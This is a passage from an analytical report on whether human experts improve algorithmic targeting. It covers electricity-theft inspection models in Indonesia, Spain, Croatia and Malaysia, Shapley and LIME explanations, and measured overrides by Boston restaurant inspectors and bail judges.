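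A good reviewer could still have helped. Crews made 3,474 visits that did not confirm theft. If an expert had used the records to rule out half of those customers, without ruling out any thieves, the hit rate would have risen to 84% and the officers would have had time for about 1,700 other visits. PLN didn't ask its staff to try this, so it is unknown whether they could have done it.

The comparison with the earlier rules is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. PLN did not randomly assign customers or districts to the rules or the model. Haramaini and colleagues say only that the 15.3% comes from "comparable inspection campaigns", without giving their dates, places or sizes. The sizes matter because a short list normally has a higher hit rate than a long one. If the earlier campaigns went much further down their lists than the top one in 190, part of the improvement comes from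 being more selective.

A more serious doubt is that many of the 12,407 customers on the list may already have been known offenders. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the customers they later scored. About 4.2% of all customers, nearly 100,000 people, already had a theft label in the data, and a model tends to give high scores to customers labelled as thieves in its training data. The paper doesn't mention removing them from the list. If many of them stayed on it, the crews were checking whether people who had stolen before were still doing so. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it is easier than finding thieves nobody has caught.

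The paper is also inconsistent about where the labels came from. One passage attributes them to 12,407 field inspections, the same number as in the validation, but the test data alone contain 29,387 cases of theft, more than that many inspections could have produced. If the same inspections supplied both the training labels and the validation, the 72% is not an independent result.

The field seems to have been harder for the model than the test data. In the test, the model flagged about 5% of customers and was right about 79% of them. It should have been right more often about the highest-scoring one in 190, but the crews confirmed only 72%. Some thieves may have restored their meters before the officers arrived. The test may also have rewarded the model for repeating PLN's past choices. Haramaini and colleagues acknowledge that the known thefts understate the true number because PLN could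 inspect only high-priority customers. The model also represents each district by its rate of known theft, which depends partly on where officers have looked.

The model probably did find theft more efficiently than the old rules. At the old rules' hit rate of 15.3%, the same number of visits would have found about 1,900 cases, and only a great deal of bias could account for the other 7,000 the model found. But the paper's headline figure, "4.7 times as efficient", is more precise than the evidence allows. The figure also doesn't reflect differences in the value of each theft. The researchers ranked customers by probability and estimated recoverable revenue at 1.2 million rupiah a year for every confirmed case.

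### What a rise in the hit rate reveals about the experts

Jamaica's electricity company, JPS, used its employees' experience earlier in the process, when the model was built. According to the World Bank's *Machine Learning Helps Power Down Electricity Theft in Jamaica*, staff had relied on their knowledge of repeat offenders and spent hours searching meter data for suspicious accounts. Data scientists from The Impact Lab, a Chicago firm, asked them which variables to watch and used the answers to build a model for large and commercial accounts. Staff could then study each account through charts and maps of its usage. The hit rate doubled in the first months, but the World Bank gives neither the starting figure nor a comparison group. Since the model partly automated the staff's own checks, they would have needed other information to improve on its flags.

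In all three of these campaigns, the main evidence is a hit rate before and after a change. Such a comparison covers everything that changed at once. In Croatia that included the software, the investigators' screens, the type of customer visited and perhaps the mix of faults and thefts. The effect of the review alone is:

effect of the review on the hit rate = share of flags dismissed × (hit rate among visited customers − share of NTL among dismissed customers)

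In the Croatian trial, the investigators dismissed 177 of 318 resolved flags, or 56%, and the hit rate among visited customers was 43%. We can't tell from the before-and-after figures how much the review contributed, because they would be the same whether or not the dismissed customers had NTL. If none of them did, the review added almost 24 percentage points to the hit rate, nearly all of the 27-point rise since 2024, and the software's unreviewed list would have been less than four points better than the old inspections. If they had NTL just as often as the visited customers, the review added nothing, and the whole rise came from the list or from the change in baseline.

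They do, however, set an upper limit on the experts' contribution. The review raises the hit rate most when every dismissal is correct, so it can't add more than the share of flags dismissed multiplied by the hit rate among the rest. If experts elsewhere dismiss 5% of flags and crews find NTL in 43% of the remaining visits, the review has added at most about two points, however much the hit rate has improved since the previous year. In West Java, where officers seem to have dismissed nobody, the limit is zero.

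The formula covers only dismissals. To judge additions, a company would need a separate hit rate for customers its experts added to the list, and none of these companies reports one. The Croatian software opened all 376 cases automatically, so a customer whom an investigator suspected for other reasons would not appear in the trial's figures.

A higher hit rate also doesn't mean a company finds more NTL. If HEP ODS worked 250 days in 2024, its crews found about 670 faults and thefts in an average 14 days, compared with 60 in the 14 days of the trial. The trial was small and presumably ran alongside the usual inspections, so it didn't reduce the company's total. But a manager who judged the review by its hit rate alone could raise that rate further by having the investigators dismiss every doubtful case, and the crews would then find even fewer faults and thefts.

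## Spain and Malaysia: putting experts' knowledge into the model

An investigator who dismisses a flag affects only one visit, but if she tells the model's developers why the flag was wrong and they correct the model, the change affects every customer with the same features. Researchers working with utilities in Spain and Malaysia have used experts' knowledge this way to edit the training data, remove features or add rules.

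### Naturgy's uneven results

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in Barcelona built a detection system for Naturgy, which distributes electricity and gas in Spain. Until then, staff had used simple rules to choose which customers to inspect, such as visiting homes that had used nothing for a long time. Coma-Puig's doctoral thesis on the project, *Human-Aware Application of Data Science Techniques* (2022), reports that these inspections found NTL hardly more often than visits to randomly chosen customers.

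The model did much better. Coma-Puig keeps the old hit rate confidential, saying only that it was a small single-digit percentage, but reports the model's hit rate as a multiple of it. The model's rate was 12, 5 and 5 times as high in three medium-sized towns, and 4.5 times as high in a national campaign of 10,000 customers. Months later the company visited the next 10,000 customers on the same list, and the hit rate barely changed. The model could evidently separate suspicious customers from the rest, but within the top 20,000 a higher score did little to predict a hit.

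The best results came from campaigns aimed at one type of customer. Hit rates exceeded 50% on several occasions among people who had cancelled their contract but still had a working connection. Naturgy also asked for help with customers whose meters recorded no consumption, because staff couldn't tell an empty house from a tampered meter. Campaigns using the model for this group covered four regions, with hit rates ranging from about 10% to 36%. Staff chose whom to visit from among the top-scoring customers, so all these hit rates reflect both the model's scores and the staff's choices.

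Other campaigns failed for no obvious reason. Two very similar ones had hit rates of 20% and 2%. Regional bias was one cause. Among customers without a contract, the company had found more NTL in Madrid than anywhere else, so the model scored Madrid's customers too high. The researchers solved this by running one campaign for Madrid and another for the rest of Spain.

Repeat offenders caused a different problem, which Coma-Puig, Calvo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A case study of improving a non-technical losses detection system through explainability*. The model relied heavily on the results of past visits, since people whom technicians had caught once often stole again. The pattern was correct, but staff already knew it and used it, so a list full of known offenders did little to help them find new ones.

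The researchers proposed exploratory visits to customers unlike those in the records, but Naturgy never made them because it expected to find few cases and wanted quick results. The remaining option was to correct the model by hand, which meant someone first had to find out what the model had learned.

The researchers also changed what the model predicted. At first it estimated the probability of NTL, so a broken meter that had missed a few weeks' electricity counted as much in training as a year of theft. In one test on past inspections, the 42 customers with the highest scores had yielded 37,838 kWh, about a tenth of the 366,088 kWh from the 42 customers who had yielded the most. Coma-Puig and Carmona therefore trained the model to predict recovered energy (*Non-Technical Losses Detection in Energy Consumption Focusing on Energy Recovery and Explainability*, 2022). Its predictions were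 now in kWh, which also made them easier to explain.

### Shapley values in kilowatt-hours

A Shapley value is the share of a prediction that comes from one feature. Lloyd Shapley devised this way of dividing a total in 1953, to split the winnings of a team game fairly among the players. Here, the features are the players and the predicted energy is the winnings.

The calculation starts from a base value, the average among the customers in the training data. It then adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on which features came before, so the method averages over every possible order:

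Shapley value of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p! ] × [ val(S with i) − val(S) ]

Here p is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and val(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are available. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In an invented example, a customer's consumption has dropped, the meter has sent no readings for months, and the contracted power (the most electricity the customer may draw at once) is high.

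| Features available | Predicted energy |
|---|---|
| None (base value) | 100 kWh |
| Drop | 700 kWh |
| Missing readings | 400 kWh |
| High power | 100 kWh |
| Drop and missing readings | 1,600 kWh |
| Drop and high power | 1,000 kWh |
| Missing readings and high power | 700 kWh |
| All three | 2,200 kWh |

If the drop comes first, it raises the prediction by 600 kWh, from 100 to 700. It adds 1,200 kWh if only the missing readings came before it, 900 if only the high power did, and 1,500 if it comes last. Three features can come in six orders, of which two put the drop first and two put it last. The drop's Shapley value is the average over the six orders, (2 × 600 + 1,200 + 900 + 2 × 1,500) ÷ 6, or 1,050 kWh. The same steps give 750 kWh for the missing readings and 300 kWh for the high power. The three values add up to 2,100 kWh, the difference between the base value and the prediction.

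High power adds nothing on its own, but it has a value of 300 kWh because it raises the prediction when the model also has one of the other features. Two features that contribute equally have the same value, and a feature the model doesn't use has a value of zero.

With 20 features there are already more than a million sets to try. The Catalan team used TreeSHAP, a program that relies on the structure of decision trees to avoid trying each set separately. For a model with 3,060 trees, it took about four minutes on an ordinary processor.

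A value of 750 kWh for missing readings means that they raised the model's prediction by that much. An expert still has to judge whether the model is right to treat missing readings as a sign of theft. But the values show her which facts the score already includes, which should make her less likely to count one of them twice. They also gave Naturgy's staff something definite to discuss with the researchers. According to Coma-Puig and colleagues, asking staff what the researchers should know about a region often produced nothing useful, but staff could give useful answers when asked why the model had learned a particular pattern.

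### Why LIME was less useful to reviewers

The team had first tried LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of a customer's data, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

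Coma-Puig and colleagues used LIME to explain the model's prediction of about 2,100 kWh for a customer from whom Naturgy had recovered about 3,000 kWh. Two runs gave different explanations because the random copies differed, and changing the setting for how close a copy must be to count gave a third. The second explanation also listed threats against technicians and past disconnections, neither of which the model used in its calculation. The researchers picked this customer to illustrate LIME's faults, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

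Both faults can affect whether a reviewer dismisses a flag. A reviewer who knows that the "threat" was only a barking dog might dismiss this customer's flag, although the threat had no effect on the score. Two colleagues could also receive different reasons for the same flag and reach opposite decisions, even if they agree on everything in the file. TreeSHAP avoids both problems because it always returns the same values for the same model and customer, and it gives unused features a value of zero.

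Coma-Puig and colleagues acknowledge the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's more radical view that organisations should use models simple enough to read directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. They kept their complex model because it was accurate and needed little adjustment for each new campaign. Even a faithful explanation of a model may not help reviewers make better decisions.

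### Rules that check the reasons for a flag

In 2018, before it settled on Shapley values, the team used LIME to double-check flags automatically. *A quality control method for fraud detection on utility customers*, by Coma Puig and Carmona Vargas, applied this check to customers without a contract. LIME listed the features that had raised each customer's score most, and rules based on human knowledge then discarded customers whose listed features didn't justify a high score.

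In a campaign simulated using past inspections, 72 of every 100 customers on the original list had NTL. The rules kept only 21 of every 100, and 18 of those 21 had NTL, which raised the hit rate from 72% to about 85%.

Technicians had already visited every customer in this test, so the results also show how many of the discarded customers had NTL, a figure missing from the Croatian trial. Of the 79 discarded, 54 had NTL, or 68%. The rules barely separated bad flags from good ones, and they discarded three quarters of the NTL cases on the list. At the break-even probability of 0.20 used earlier, the company would have lost money by cancelling those visits. If it had crews for only 21 visits, the rules might still have helped, but the fair comparison would then be with the 21 highest-scoring customers on the original list, whose NTL rate may also have been above 72%. Coma-Puig and colleagues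 attribute the large number of discarded NTL cases to LIME, whose unrealistic explanations made most flags look unjustified.

A later rule used Shapley values to discard customers when the feature that most raised their prediction was unrelated to consumption, such as their town or past offences. The team again tested the rule on past inspections.

| Length of the list | Energy per visit without the rule | Energy per visit with the rule | Gain |
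|---|---|---|---|
| 528 customers | 887 kWh | 944 kWh | 6% |
| 211 customers | 1,266 kWh | 1,398 kWh | 10% |
| 106 customers | 1,555 kWh | 1,742 kWh | 12% |
| 42 customers | 1,740 kWh | 2,329 kWh | 34% |

The improvement appears at every list length, which is encouraging, but the longer lists include the shorter ones, and a few large cases could explain much of the 34%. If the rule removed 11 or more of the 42 customers and no others replaced them, the company would have recovered less energy in total.

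Both rules use only data the model already had, so neither draws on private information. They add a general belief about which evidence to trust. Such a belief can improve a model trained on a biased selection of customers, but it can't supply facts about individual customers, such as that a particular bakery closed in March.

### A 260,000 kWh outlier and two removed features

The most direct way to use an expert's knowledge is to change the model before it produces a list. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (2020, revised 2021), Coma-Puig and Carmona proposed that the employee in charge of a campaign study the model's Shapley values, correct whatever looks wrong, retrain the model and look again. Accuracy should not fall noticeably from one round to the next.

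The researchers demonstrated the method on houses and flats in one Spanish region with over a million customers. Technicians had found NTL in about 10,500 cases and none in almost 300,000. The researchers trained the model on 80% of these cases, checked each round of training on another 10% and kept the last 10% for a final test.

In each round they measured the ranking's quality by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which weights energy less the further down the list it is recovered. A kWh from the third customer counts half as much as one from the first. A perfect ranking scores 1.

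| Round | Change | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.44 |
| 1 | Largest case cut from 260,000 to 66,000 kWh | 0.43 |
| 2 | Number of threats against technicians removed | 0.42 |
| 3 | Number of NTL cases ever found in the zone removed | 0.44 |

The outlier was found because one Shapley value was unusually large. The time since a failed routine visit had raised one customer's prediction by 25,000 kWh, ten times its next-highest effect on any prediction. The cause was one case in which Naturgy had recovered 260,000 kWh, as much as a typical customer there uses in 74 years. The next-largest case was about 50,000 kWh. The model learned by minimising squared errors, so predicting zero for the largest case was penalised about 27 times as heavily as predicting zero for the second-largest. Any feature of the customer in the largest case could therefore distort the predictions for others.

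Asking whether the pattern made sense would not have exposed the problem. A customer who has tampered with the meter has good reason to avoid technicians, and Coma-Puig and colleagues' figures for a similar model support this. Among customers from whom the company recovered between 3,500 and 35,000 kWh, 13% had a failed routine visit on record, compared with 2.4% of all inspected customers. The pattern was real, but a few huge cases had exaggerated it. Cutting the largest case's label to 66,000 kWh kept it in first place but reduced its weight from 27 times that of the second-largest to less than twice. The researchers chose the new figure by judgement, dividing the old one by about four.

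The team removed the feature for threats because it had the least influence on the model overall. That reason is questionable, because a rare feature can have a tiny average influence even if it is decisive for the few customers it concerns. Threats are rare, but the team's own list of features describes them as a clear sign of tampering. An expert who hears of a threat should now take it fully into account, because the score no longer reflects it.

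The number of NTL cases ever found in a customer's zone gave the model largely the same information as the number found there in the past year. Among the customers with the highest scores, a high all-time count sometimes raised the prediction and sometimes lowered it. The past-year count had a clear effect, so the researchers kept that one.

In the final test, the 200 top-ranked customers yielded 257,039 kWh with the corrected model and 249,243 kWh with the original, a gain of about 3%, or 39 kWh per visit. At an illustrative price of €0.20 per kWh, the gain would be worth around €1,560 for the whole campaign, roughly what a company might pay an analyst for a week.

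A gain of 7,796 kWh is small enough to come from one or two customers. The researchers split the cases at random only once, and another split might have produced a loss. They call their own example "rather naive", and they apparently made the decisions that the method assigns to a company expert. They also examined the Shapley values of the top 200 test customers before removing the last feature, so the test was not fully independent of the corrections. That probably matters little, because they were studying explanations rather than inspection results.

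The choice of test customers is a bigger limitation. The main argument for correcting the model is that it will do better among customers unlike those Naturgy used to visit, but the test included only customers Naturgy had visited. A good correction can even lower the model's score on such a test. If Madrid is over-represented in the records, a model that favours Madrid too strongly may do well on them but badly in the rest of Spain. An earlier Naturgy model had a hit rate of 64% in a test of this kind, while hit rates in the field could be as low as 2%.

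Coma-Puig and Carmona did not test the corrected model in the field. Naturgy could have run a fairly cheap trial by producing a list from each version of the model and inspecting only the customers who appeared on just one list. If two lists of 200 had 170 customers in common, that would have taken 60 visits. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that Shapley values help people find strange training data, but very weak evidence that fixing those data recovers more energy.

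### Endesa: using what inspectors wrote down

The corrections at Naturgy relied on data that were already in the model. Endesa, another large Spanish electricity company, tried to add information from inspectors' written notes. León de Mora, Biscarri Triviño and colleagues (2011) built an early version of the system with text mining, which turns text into data that software can analyse. In a test phase, the system gave Endesa's experts a report on each customer with extra information and a summarised result, and the experts decided what to do.

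In *Improving Knowledge-Based Systems with statistical techniques, text mining, and neural networks* (2014), Guerrero Alonso, León de Mora and colleagues extracted patterns from samples of Endesa's data, including inspectors' written comments, and turned them into rules. They combined these with rules based on the inspectors' own knowledge and tested the system on samples from the company's databases.

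Written comments can turn inspectors' private information into data. If an inspector once wrote "roof collapsed, nobody living here" (an invented comment), the system can lower the customer's score even if no colleague remembers the house. But only customers who have been visited have an inspector's comment, so the comments mostly add information about people the company already knows.

By 2018, Endesa's researchers had turned to customers with no recorded consumption, the group that had troubled Naturgy. Inspections of these customers seldom found NTL. Guerrero Alonso, Monedero Goicoechea and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Technical Losses Reduction by Improving the Inspections Accuracy in a Power Utility*, filtered them with text mining and a neural network, then applied a decision tree and a second neural network that groups similar customers. They report that the success rate of inspections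 tripled with the text mining and the other methods combined. Tripling could mean a rise from 3% to 9% or from 12% to 36%, so the new rate may still be low.

### Malaysia: fuzzy rules after the classifier

In Malaysia, experts' rules shortened a list that a model had already made. Nagi, Yap and colleagues (2010) had developed a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of past cases, to preselect suspicious customers for inspection by Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the electricity company of peninsular Malaysia. In *Improving SVM-based nontechnical loss detection in power utility*, Nagi, Yap and colleagues (2011) added human expertise as fuzzy if-then rules and report that TNB's hit rate rose from 60% to 72%.

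A fuzzy rule uses degrees instead of a sharp cutoff. To take invented numbers, an ordinary rule might treat a 50% fall in consumption as suspicious and a 49% fall as harmless. A fuzzy rule might treat a 30% fall as suspicious to degree 0.3 and a 60% fall as suspicious to degree 0.9, then combine that degree with others, such as one for a history of irregular bills. This suits experts, who can often say that a large drop at an old address looks bad but can't name the exact percentage at which a drop becomes suspicious.

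As in Croatia, the rise alone isn't enough to judge how well the rules worked. If they only removed customers from a list with a 60% hit rate, they must have removed at least one in six, and exactly one in six only if none of the removed customers had NTL. If they removed half the list, 48% of the removed customers had NTL, and most companies would have wanted to visit them.

The hand-written rules in Brazil were used to find NTL without a learned model, and they did slightly worse than guessing. TNB's task was easier because it applied its rules to a list the classifier had already produced, on which most customers had NTL. Experts' rules may well be more useful as a check on a model than as a replacement for one, although two studies in different countries can't establish that.

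### The age of the evidence

TNB's figures are about 15 years old, Endesa's tripled success rate dates from 2018, and Naturgy's human-in-the-loop test dates from 2020. Since then, utilities have installed many smart meters and models have improved, so experts today may find different mistakes to correct. The hit rates should not serve as forecasts for a new campaign.

*Artificial intelligence methods for anomaly detection in energy consumption* (2025) presents a system for detecting anomalies in consumption in Cuba, where employees read meters by hand and a spreadsheet raises alerts based on weighted criteria. Typing errors and wrong codes make these alerts unreliable. A utility with such errors has to correct its records before experts can learn much from a model's explanations.

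*Explainable artificial intelligence for prediction of non-technical losses in electricity distribution networks* uses Shapley values to explain a neural network trained on records of staff procedures as well as customers' consumption. The staff records are useful because some non-technical losses begin with the company's own mistakes. In the related field of identifying which appliances a household is running from its smart-meter data, *XNILMBoost* (2024) uses explanations during training. The developers specify in advance how much influence the features should have, and training steers the model towards that. Coma-Puig and Carmona had also hoped to automate part of the expert's work by having software suggest corrections.

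### Correcting the model or overriding it

Correcting the model saves the most work when one mistake affects a whole group, as with the holiday flats mentioned earlier. Suppose the model scores 2,000 of these flats too high and 300 of them are on the list (invented figures). An expert would need 75 hours to review the 300 at 15 minutes a file. If the company can get a register of holiday flats, an analyst can add it to the model and test the correction on past visits before anyone relies on it.

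But a model can't learn much from facts as rare as Meehl's broken leg. Naturgy's reference model learned from about 303,000 inspected customers, of whom 3.5% had NTL. A fact that holds for one customer in 10,000 would appear about 30 times in those data, and at the average rate only about one of those 30 customers would have NTL. An expert who knows that a house burned down last week doesn't need past cases to see that inspecting it would be pointless, and the crew may already have made the trip by the time the fact reaches a database.

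Building an expert's correction into the model also spreads the expert's mistakes. Coma-Puig and Carmona included regional income in the Naturgy system, reasoning that if people in poorer regions commit more fraud, unusual consumption there should get priority. If that premise is wrong, the model will direct extra inspections to every poor town it covers, while a prejudiced reviewer can do similar damage only in the cases she reviews.

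Corrections also don't last, because Naturgy's system trained a new model for every campaign, with the latest inspection results, and the biases differed by region and changed over time. Checking each new model took time, which Coma-Puig and colleagues say led to conflict with the company. They wanted to keep revising a model until it was sound, while Naturgy sometimes needed a campaign by a fixed date. If a campaign has to go ahead before the model is sound, a desk review is the only remaining chance to catch its errors.

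## Restaurant inspections, bail and child welfare: overrides that were measured

The hit rates of the utilities described so far can't show whether the experts' overrides helped. Researchers have measured overrides directly in other public services where staff had to decide, case by case, whether their judgment was better than a model's. In Boston they compared the restaurants that hygiene inspectors chose with those that algorithms chose. In bail courts they compared judges' decisions to overrule a risk score with the score itself, and at a child-welfare hotline they compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores.

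### Boston: inspectors who preferred their own list

Boston's restaurant inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant in their district at least twice a year, but they reached only about 40% of them. In early 2016 the city tested whether algorithms could help inspectors choose which ones to visit. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) evaluated the trial in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. Most of the figures below come from a preliminary draft of that article by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues.

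The city ranked restaurants in three ways. Inspectors listed them in the order they intended to visit. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of violations at past inspections. A more complex algorithm, a random forest, averaged the predictions of many decision trees trained on past inspections and on reviews and other data from Yelp.

Every two weeks, the city's data team took the top restaurants from each ranking, removed duplicates, shuffled the rest and gave each inspector the list. The department asked inspectors to work down the list in order. It told them that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but not that an algorithm had picked them.

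The inspectors had time for only some of the restaurants, and they mostly went to the ones they had picked themselves. The table covers the 674 restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. A minor fault such as standing water counts as one point, a critical violation as two, and a direct risk of food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, as five.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points per visit |
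|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm averaged about five points more than those picked only by the inspectors, equivalent to one extra serious fault per visit. The random forest did no better than the simple average, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of up to four points either way.

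The table also gives a rough estimate of how many points the inspectors missed by overriding, assuming the restaurants they skipped were like the ones they visited. The inspectors made 280 visits. The same number of visits would have found about 12% more points if they had followed the shuffled order, and about 41% more if they had gone only to restaurants on an algorithm's list.

That assumption may overstate the algorithms' advantage. Inspectors may have visited the restaurants the algorithms chose mainly when they already suspected a problem, so the high scores may partly reflect the inspectors' own knowledge. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings, which makes this less likely, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. An earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *How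 Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), defines the groups differently and puts the advantage at four to four and a half points, so the size of the gain is less certain than its existence.

When city staff asked the inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common answer was distance. The algorithms ignored travel, and the inspectors said they had tried to visit nearby restaurants. Glaeser and colleagues checked the inspectors' routes and found that an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one the inspector went to next.

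The evidence did not support other possible justifications either. The restaurants that inspectors picked were not significantly more overdue for a visit, more popular or more likely to have serious violations. Inspectors may have trusted old rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood, older businesses and cheaper places, and the restaurants that inspectors ranked highly were older on average. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation because nobody had told the inspectors about them. Friendship with owners is also an unlikely explanation because inspectors changed districts every two years.

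Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other aims of the department, but without improving the results. They also interviewed 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. In the draft, which covers 29 departments, one manager's reason was that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections around the start of the season, which software might not take into account. That is sensible, but the baseball calendar is public, so a department could add it to the model instead of relying on each inspector to remember it. In another department, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations. Boston eventually dropped its programme.

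Electricity companies can use the same distance check. If a crew says a flagged customer was too far away, the company can compare that trip with the one the crew made instead. Distance will sometimes be a better excuse than it was in Boston, because a rural crew may have to drive an hour to reach one farm.

The outcome measure is harder to transfer. A restaurant visit nearly always produces some points, so Boston could detect a large difference from only 57 visits to restaurants picked by a single algorithm. Most theft inspections find nothing. If a better list raised a utility's hit rate from 15% to 22.5%, 57 visits would find about 13 cases instead of nine, which could easily be luck. On the other hand, Boston's inspectors scored the restaurants they chose themselves, and some inspectors are stricter than others. A utility avoids part of this problem if one employee reviews the flags and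 another examines the meters.

Boston's inspectors also had more reason to override than a desk reviewer has. They walked the same district for up to two years and could see things that are not in any file. They had written their own lists first, so they weighed each restaurant an algorithm picked against one they had already chosen. A reviewer who has not made her own list may be more willing to accept the model's.

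### Bail: how to judge an override when the outcome is missing

If a bail judge releases a defendant before trial, the court eventually learns whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again, but if she detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. Similarly, when a reviewer dismisses a theft flag, the records don't show whether there was theft.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the value of overrides despite this gap. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

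A simple comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair, because a lenient judge takes more risks than a strict one even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores:

effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores

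A positive result means her overrides made the decisions worse. The first rate is in the court records, but researchers have to estimate the second because judges detained some defendants with low scores.

The estimate relies on the court assigning cases to judges by rota. Within a given shift, the assignment is close to random, so judges see similar defendants on average. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain score. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate for defendants below that score, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value at that point is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom judges detained. They repeated this for a range of scores.

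The same method would work for a desk review. Suppose a company distributes its flags at random among three reviewers (all figures are invented).

| Reviewer | Share of flags sent to a crew | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 31% |
| Boris | 85% | 33% |
| Clara | 75% | 35% |

The hit rate falls by two percentage points for every additional ten percentage points of flags that a reviewer sends on. Extending this trend to 100% gives a hit rate of 30%, so about 30% of all flagged customers have NTL, although no reviewer sent a crew to all of them. Of every 100 flagged customers, Clara sent crews to 75, and 35% of those had NTL, which is 26.25 cases. The other 3.75 of the expected 30 cases are among the 25 customers she dismissed, so about 15% of those have NTL.

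Clara's dismissals are only half as likely to have NTL as the average flag, which looks like good work, but she could have dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of her flags without opening a file. To find out how well that would have worked, the company repeats the calculation for only the highest-scoring 75% of flags. If the result is 37%, Clara's hit rate is two points lower than the model alone would have achieved with the same number of visits. In that case, her review was better than visiting every flag but worse than dropping the lowest-scoring ones.

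By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The 2025 journal version keeps the 90% figure.

Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. This implies that the detained defendants would have had a rate of only about 9%, so judges seem to have detained people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot.

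The method also depends on the line reasonably predicting what happens at 100%. Angelova and colleagues tried curves instead of straight lines, and a version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. Even in that version, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment of cases, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse. The Croatian trial's results were similarly consistent with a review that helped a lot or one that did harm.

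The law in this city allowed judges no aim other than preventing misconduct, but they may still care more about a violent crime than a missed hearing. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed 95% of them.

### What the better judges did differently

About one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. These judges overrode it no less often than the others and had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background predicted performance. The differences between judges persisted from the first half of their cases to the second, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

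Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked, such as details of the charge or a court officer's warning that the defendant was a danger to others. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to the officers' warnings, which were good predictors. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges looked at mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

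Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. A theft reviewer might react the same way after reading that a local bakery stole electricity for years, and stop dismissing flags on bakeries even with good evidence that they have closed.

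These findings suggest that having private information doesn't always justify an expert in overriding a model. The weaker judges had such information but couldn't tell which parts of it mattered.

Pressure to follow the algorithm doesn't necessarily help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants as the algorithm recommended, but misconduct rates changed little. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame for mistakes. A theft reviewer has a similar incentive to approve flags, because she can blame the model if the crew finds nothing but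 is responsible herself if she dismisses a flag and the customer turns out to be stealing.

Bail decisions are more like a desk review than restaurant inspections are. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Bail decisions involved no travel, but comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate is equivalent to comparing reviewers with a model at the same number of visits.

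The court's outcome measure was better than a utility's in one respect. Court and police records don't depend on the judge who made the decision, while an inspection result can be wrong because the technician missed a hidden cable or took a bribe. Arrests do miss some crimes, however. A utility would have to count recovered energy as well as hits.

Few utilities have enough reviewers to copy the method exactly. A line fitted across 62 judges is fairly reliable, but with only three analysts its slope could be almost anything. Unlike a court, though, a utility can check a reviewer's decision to dismiss a customer by sending a crew to inspect anyway.

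### Child welfare: scores based on missing records

The studies of inspectors and judges suggest that most people should override the model less. But a fault in a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows why removing people from the decision can also be dangerous.

Staff at the county's hotline receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records including earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. It estimates how likely each child is to be taken into care or reported again, and shows the highest score of any child in the case. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, a worker who decides not to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

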